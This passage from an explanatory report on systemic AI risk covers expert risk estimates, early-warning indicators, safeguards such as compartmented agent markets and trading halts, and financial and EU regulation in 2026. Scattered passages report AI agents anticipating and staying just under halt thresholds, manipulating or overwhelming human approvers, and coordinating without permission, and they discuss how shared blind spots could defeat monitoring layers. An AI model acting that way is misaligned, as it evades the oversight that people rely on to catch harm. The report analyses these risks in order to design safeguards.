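| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition that encourages unsafe AI | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

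Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. These estimates shouldn't be combined into one figure, because the result depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were all descriptions of the same disaster, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer it.

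The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, not how closely the experts agreed. They disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, which an average can hide. If 90 experts say 2% and 10 say 80%, the average is 9.8%, even though no expert gave that estimate.

Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, but their errors were probably not independent. If the errors had a correlation of only 0.1, even the largest group would be equivalent to fewer than ten independent experts. People in the same field read the same papers, and the participants saw one another's answers between rounds, which may have cleared up misunderstandings but may also have made their errors more alike. The sample may also over-represent worried experts, because some volunteered and each rated only the risks they specialised in.

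Nobody can yet check these forecasts, and waiting until 2030 would help little. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance in five years and another gives it 1%. If nothing happens, the evidence favours the second expert by only 1.1 to one. Reaching ten to one would take about 24 five-year periods without a catastrophe, or 120 years.

Forecasting tournaments offer a loose comparison. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but these use a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths. They also describe their own results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which for an estimate of 10% allows anything from 1% to 100%. Domain experts often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a good record on short-range questions. But a good record on such questions doesn't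 guarantee good judgement about AI. In a large tournament in 2022, both groups gave AI less than a 10% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

The survey's question also differs from the one about systemic failure. A loss of $100 billion is under 0.1% of the world's yearly output, so many events could pass that threshold without stopping any essential function. One of the 24 categories, multi-agent risks, includes cascading failures among AI systems, but such a catastrophe could happen without the whole network losing a function. The category closest to loss of fallback is overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth among the risks that most worried the experts but only twentieth for expected harm. The experts may think it would do limited damage within five years, or a slow loss of skill may be hard to measure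 in deaths and dollars.

### Warning signs

Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a collapse, because their amplification factor rises towards one. Suppose small shocks keep adding false entries to a shared database and editors keep removing them. As the factor rises, each shock lingers longer and the shocks pile up:

| Amplification factor per week | Time for half of a shock to disappear | Variance of the error, relative to that of a single week's shocks |
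|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 7 weeks | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 weeks | 50 times |

An observer could therefore watch for slower recovery and larger swings without knowing exactly where the threshold is. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested this on a whole lake in Michigan by gradually adding predatory fish until the food web changed. Compared with an undisturbed lake nearby, the lake showed signs of instability more than a year before the change was complete.

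Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues studied major crashes in American financial markets over the past century and found that the markets hadn't recovered more slowly from shocks beforehand, although their swings had grown. Swings can also grow because the shocks themselves have become larger, rather than because the system is closer to failure. Similarly, a hospital may take longer to recover from an outage because its best engineer is on holiday.

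Slow change is hard to detect. With 50 monthly measurements and a true amplification factor of 0.8, the estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.17. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 might therefore go unnoticed after four years of careful records, even though it would eventually double the level of error in a database to which people kept adding mistakes at the same rate.

Most alarms for a rare event will be false even if the indicator is good. Suppose one year in 100 comes just before a collapse, and an indicator gives an alarm in 80% of those years and in 10% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 years it would give 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about 12 alarms in 13 would be false. Officials who had acted on several false alarms might well ignore the next alarm.

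The Zurich and St. Gallen report proposes using the insurance market as an indicator. Rising premiums, lower limits on cover, new exclusions and stricter demands for documents could show that insurers no longer think they can manage a risk. So far there are few of these signs. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August that insurers, including QBE and Beazley, were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. This is only mildly reassuring, because insurers can misjudge a shared risk too. Before 2008, the insurance group AIG sold cheap protection against losses on mortgage investments and then needed a government rescue.

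Another possible indicator is how closely companies' risks depend on one another. Research by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, which Cueto also cites, found that Fortune 100 companies report 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019. AI adoption is one reason, but companies may also be describing risks they already had more thoroughly.

Better indicators would measure the network's ability to correct itself. Researchers could record how long AI models keep repeating a scientific finding after it is retracted, or how much of their normal work hospital staff can do in a drill without AI. If the delays grew steadily longer and staff could do steadily less, that would be good evidence that the network was losing this ability, though neither measure would give a probability of collapse.

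### Sudden failures, slow drift and published figures

Fault trees, spread models and stress tests suit sudden failures best, because an outage has a beginning, a set of affected parts and usually a known order of events. Fault trees work better for a faulty update, and spread models for an error that agents pass to one another. Past frequency is useful for outages small enough to happen often. None of these methods can warn of a sudden failure whose cause nobody has imagined. Watching for slower recovery wouldn't have warned anyone of CrowdStrike's update either, because the computers were working normally until the file arrived.

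Slow drift has to be measured repeatedly over many years. Counting past failures doesn't work if nobody can say when a failure began, as when countries gradually sell their grain reserves. Simulations can help if they include retraining and the loss of human skills, but their builders would have to guess how fast both happen. Experts are probably more useful for choosing what to measure than for estimating the probability of failure.

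No published figure for a worldwide failure should be treated as a probability. The percentages in the Delphi study are the most carefully collected, but they summarise beliefs about broader kinds of harm, with a much lower threshold. Claims that the chance is negligible are no better supported, because four years without such a failure are consistent with almost any rate.

Comparisons between options are more trustworthy than absolute estimates of risk. A hospital may not know whether its three AI systems each fail 1% of the time or 0.1%. But suppose a tenth of their failures have a common cause. At either failure rate, adding a fourth system that shares that cause would barely reduce the chance that all of them fail together, while halving the share of failures with a common cause would roughly halve it.

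## Measures that limit the spread of failure

People can make a network safer without knowing how likely a worldwide failure is, as long as they know which mechanism of failure a measure interrupts. Most proposals rely on variety, which limits how many members fail from the same cause; compartments, which limit how far a failure travels; spare capacity, which lets the surviving members carry the load; or deliberate delay, which gives people time to notice that something is wrong.

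### Variety

A precaution that makes each member safer can make the whole network more fragile. Haldane and May pointed out that banks may all fail together if they spread their money over the same assets. Beale, Rand and colleagues studied the resulting conflict between what suits each bank and what keeps the system stable in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011).

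Suppose there are two banks and two assets, and a bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its holdings. Each year, each asset has an 8% chance of losing 15% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 40%, independently of the other asset. A bank that holds only one asset fails after either loss. A bank that holds equal amounts of both survives a 15% loss on one, because it loses only 7.5% of its holdings, but fails if both assets lose 15% or if either loses 40%.

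| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 1% |
| Both banks hold half of each asset | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Spreading the risk more than halves each bank's chance of failure, but the two banks then always fail together, and a joint failure is 4.6 times as likely. In this example, separate holdings are better for society only if losing both banks does more than five times as much harm as losing one. That is possible, because customers of a single failed bank can move to the other. But separate holdings are riskier for each bank, so neither has a reason to choose them for society's sake.

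Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. If two banks each held a different pair of four assets, each would still fail 4.6% of the time, but both would fail together only about 0.2% of the time. This evidence comes from models rather than real banking systems.

Two hospitals that follow the majority answer of the same three AI models are like the two banks with identical holdings. Each may make fewer mistakes than with one model, but both make the same ones. They could use different sets of models if enough models really differed.

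Buying from several AI providers doesn't guarantee that their products will fail independently, because the products may share a model, a data centre or, as in Kohli's simulated market, risk rules. Even models with nothing visible in common make many of the same errors.

A hospital can test directly whether two models make different mistakes. Suppose it gives both models 500 past cases with known outcomes, and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about five cases. If they are both wrong on 25, the second model misses half of the first one's mistakes. Some of those 25 cases may be hard for every model, but the second model gives no protection on them whatever the reason.

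Variety reduces accuracy if it means using a worse model, and staff have to learn more than one system. Variety can also make small failures more frequent. The chance that at least one of the two banks fails is 19% when they hold separate assets, compared with 4.6% when they hold the same ones.

### Compartments

Compartments interrupt contagion and some cascades. When the lines between Spain and France disconnected in April 2025, for example, the blackout barely affected the rest of Europe. But compartments also make it harder for members to share small losses or help one another.

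Tomašev and colleagues propose compartments for AI agents, in the form of a controlled market where agents buy and sell services. Four layers of safeguards would protect it:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit the harm agents can do to one another and to the outside world | Identities tied to a legal owner, deposits that agents lose if they misbehave, barriers between parts of the market |
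| Safety of each agent | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Certified resistance to attack, a reliable way to stop the agent |
| Monitoring | Catch dangerous group behaviour that the other rules miss | Live risk indicators, independent human overseers, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, international standards |

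The market would be partly separate from the real economy. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check the agents' code, payments and messages before these affected anything outside the market. Barriers inside the market would, for example, stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that handles data.

The case for separation is that agents can together cause harm that nobody could predict from testing them individually, and a boundary gives people a chance to stop that harm before it reaches a bank or a power grid. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful system, because overseers can record what agents exchange but still struggle to interpret what happens inside a model.

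A completely sealed market would be safest but of little use, since agents are valuable largely because they affect the real world. Any connection to the outside could also let a failure through. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, and they recommend trying several designs on narrow tasks first. Separation may also be hard to maintain, since agents can coordinate without permission, as the 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

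Competition could also weaken the safeguards. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers may prefer a less careful one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents, but they acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

The most serious objection is that the layers may fail together. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that disables every layer, then under the beta-factor model all four layers miss about one dangerous action in 100, compared with one in 10,000 if they failed independently.

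Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI judges decide whether agents have fulfilled complex contracts, that AI tools help monitor the market, and that other AI systems attack it to find weaknesses. If all these systems ran on the same model, one blind spot could let a harmful action past every layer. A company, a government or a group of agents could also take control of the central systems that enforce the rules, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues recognise. Using different models in different layers would help, as would simple limits that need no AI judgement, such as a maximum payment. Many of the proposed measures still need development, so there is no record of how well the layers work together.

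### Spare capacity

Spare capacity interrupts cascades in which one failure overloads the parts still working. Three AI providers of equal size can absorb the loss of one if they have 1.5 times the computing power they use on an ordinary day, while ten need only 1.11 times. A provider has little reason to pay for this without help, because much of the benefit goes to its rivals' customers.

Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, raised several ways for financial firms to keep going after a cyberattack. She put them as questions, not as firm proposals:

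- Should one institution be able to take over another's basic functions? Her example was Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, in which banks share a network of branches meant to work through blackouts.
- Should key firms have completely separate backup systems?
- Should they be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning on machines with nothing installed?

Breeden compared these options with deposit insurance, which lets customers get their money when a bank fails financially. She also said authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before.

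Organizations need less spare capacity to take over for each other if they take over only basic functions. Suppose two banks of equal size each use a fifth of their computing power for balances and card payments. Either could take over these functions for the other with 20% spare capacity, whereas taking over everything would require 100%. But each bank would need an up-to-date copy of the other's balances, so errors could spread through the copies and thieves could steal the data from either bank.

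A separate backup helps when the main system stops, but one that copies every new record also copies false ones. Rebuilding a system from bare metal can remove malicious software, but it restores any false records in the saved data. Neither measure helps much if the main system and its replacement rely on the same faulty AI model. Staff who stay in practice are a more independent reserve, though they can do only part of the work.

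### Deliberate delay

Delay interrupts feedback and fast cascades by giving people time to find out what is happening. In the Flash Crash, buyers returned after a five-second pause. The record of longer trading halts is mixed. In March 2020, American exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time after the S&P 500 index had fallen by 7%. On three of those days, the index closed even lower. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so this doesn't show that they failed.

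China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Investors had probably rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them.

AI agents could learn to anticipate a halt too. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold for a halt, so the researchers propose keeping some triggers secret. Their proposed halts start with small steps, such as raising the cost of transactions or slowing the fastest agents, and end with a pause on all non-essential activity.

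Breeden asked whether markets with AI traders need similar safeguards, including kill switches that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Cecchetti and colleagues call for stronger trading halts and changes to the capital and easily sold assets that banks must hold. But a switch that stopped only the AI agents could make a crash worse. During the Flash Crash, some shares lost almost all their buyers because trading firms' systems had switched themselves off. Staggering trades, which reduced forced selling in Kohli's simulation, avoids that problem because trading continues.

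Another way to delay agents is to make them wait for a person to approve their next step. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on this for every action. If a company's agents make 10,000 payments a day and each check takes two minutes, the company needs about 42 people checking payments full-time. Tomašev and colleagues add that highly capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve their work.

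Human approval works better at a few well-chosen points. If the company checks only the first payment to a new or changed bank account, and there are 100 of those a day, the checks take about three hours and 20 minutes. They could catch a false account number that one firm's agent had copied from another's, as long as the person checking phones the supplier instead of asking a second agent.

Delay can also limit a common-cause failure. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited for the results, only about 85,000 would have crashed. But delaying security fixes is risky. Breeden warned that attackers can study a released fix to find the weakness it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A short trial on a few machines is probably worth this risk when a fault would crash them immediately, but it would not reveal subtler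 faults, such as a model giving slightly wrong farming advice.

### What the law covers in December 2026

The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk rules to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products and services built on the models. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

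Companies that provide such models have to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties applied from August 2025, and from August 2026 the European Commission could fine companies for breaching them. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 names four risks that its signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Errors shared by rival models are not one of the four, though signatories also have to look for other systemic risks.

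Hacker and colleagues object that large-scale hallucination or discrimination counts as systemic under the Act only if it is specific to the most advanced models, even though cheaper models can do the same harm. They think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. It applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users is also a better guide to how many people could be misled at once than how advanced a model is, though it is little help in judging how easily those people could manage without the service.

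Finance has the most direct rules on shared suppliers. On 13 July 2026, Britain began to oversee "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The first four were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

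These suppliers have to manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Regulators can also require them to test how they would cope with disruption, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The oversight covers only services that are critical to finance, and banks remain responsible for their own backup plans.

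None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Parliament's Treasury Committee had called in January for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The gap matters because 53% of the high-materiality systems at British financial firms, those most important to the business, already use AI from outside suppliers, according to an official survey cited in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

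The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Regulators used financial firms' registers of technology contracts to identify critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oversight starts with about 30 supervisors and includes yearly risk analyses and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

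The EU regime also has limits. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators may have little control over the cloud providers despite the list. Regulators can oversee a supplier's own suppliers mainly by examining how that supplier subcontracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). They signalled at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that DORA could eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

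Together, these rules leave several mechanisms largely untouched:

| Mechanism | Coverage by these rules |
|---|---|
| Outage at a shared supplier | Covered for designated suppliers to finance |
| Fault in one of the most advanced models | Covered by the AI Act if the risk counts as systemic |
| Errors shared by rival models | Not directly addressed |
| Contagion between different organisations' agents | Not directly addressed |
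| Feedback through training data | Not directly addressed |
| Loss of human skills | Financial firms need backup plans, but no general duty to keep people able to work without AI |

British financial firms will have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. This should help regulators find firms that depend on the same supplier, but it won't reveal which companies' models make the same mistakes. The AI Act's tests won't necessarily reveal that either, because each provider assesses its own models.
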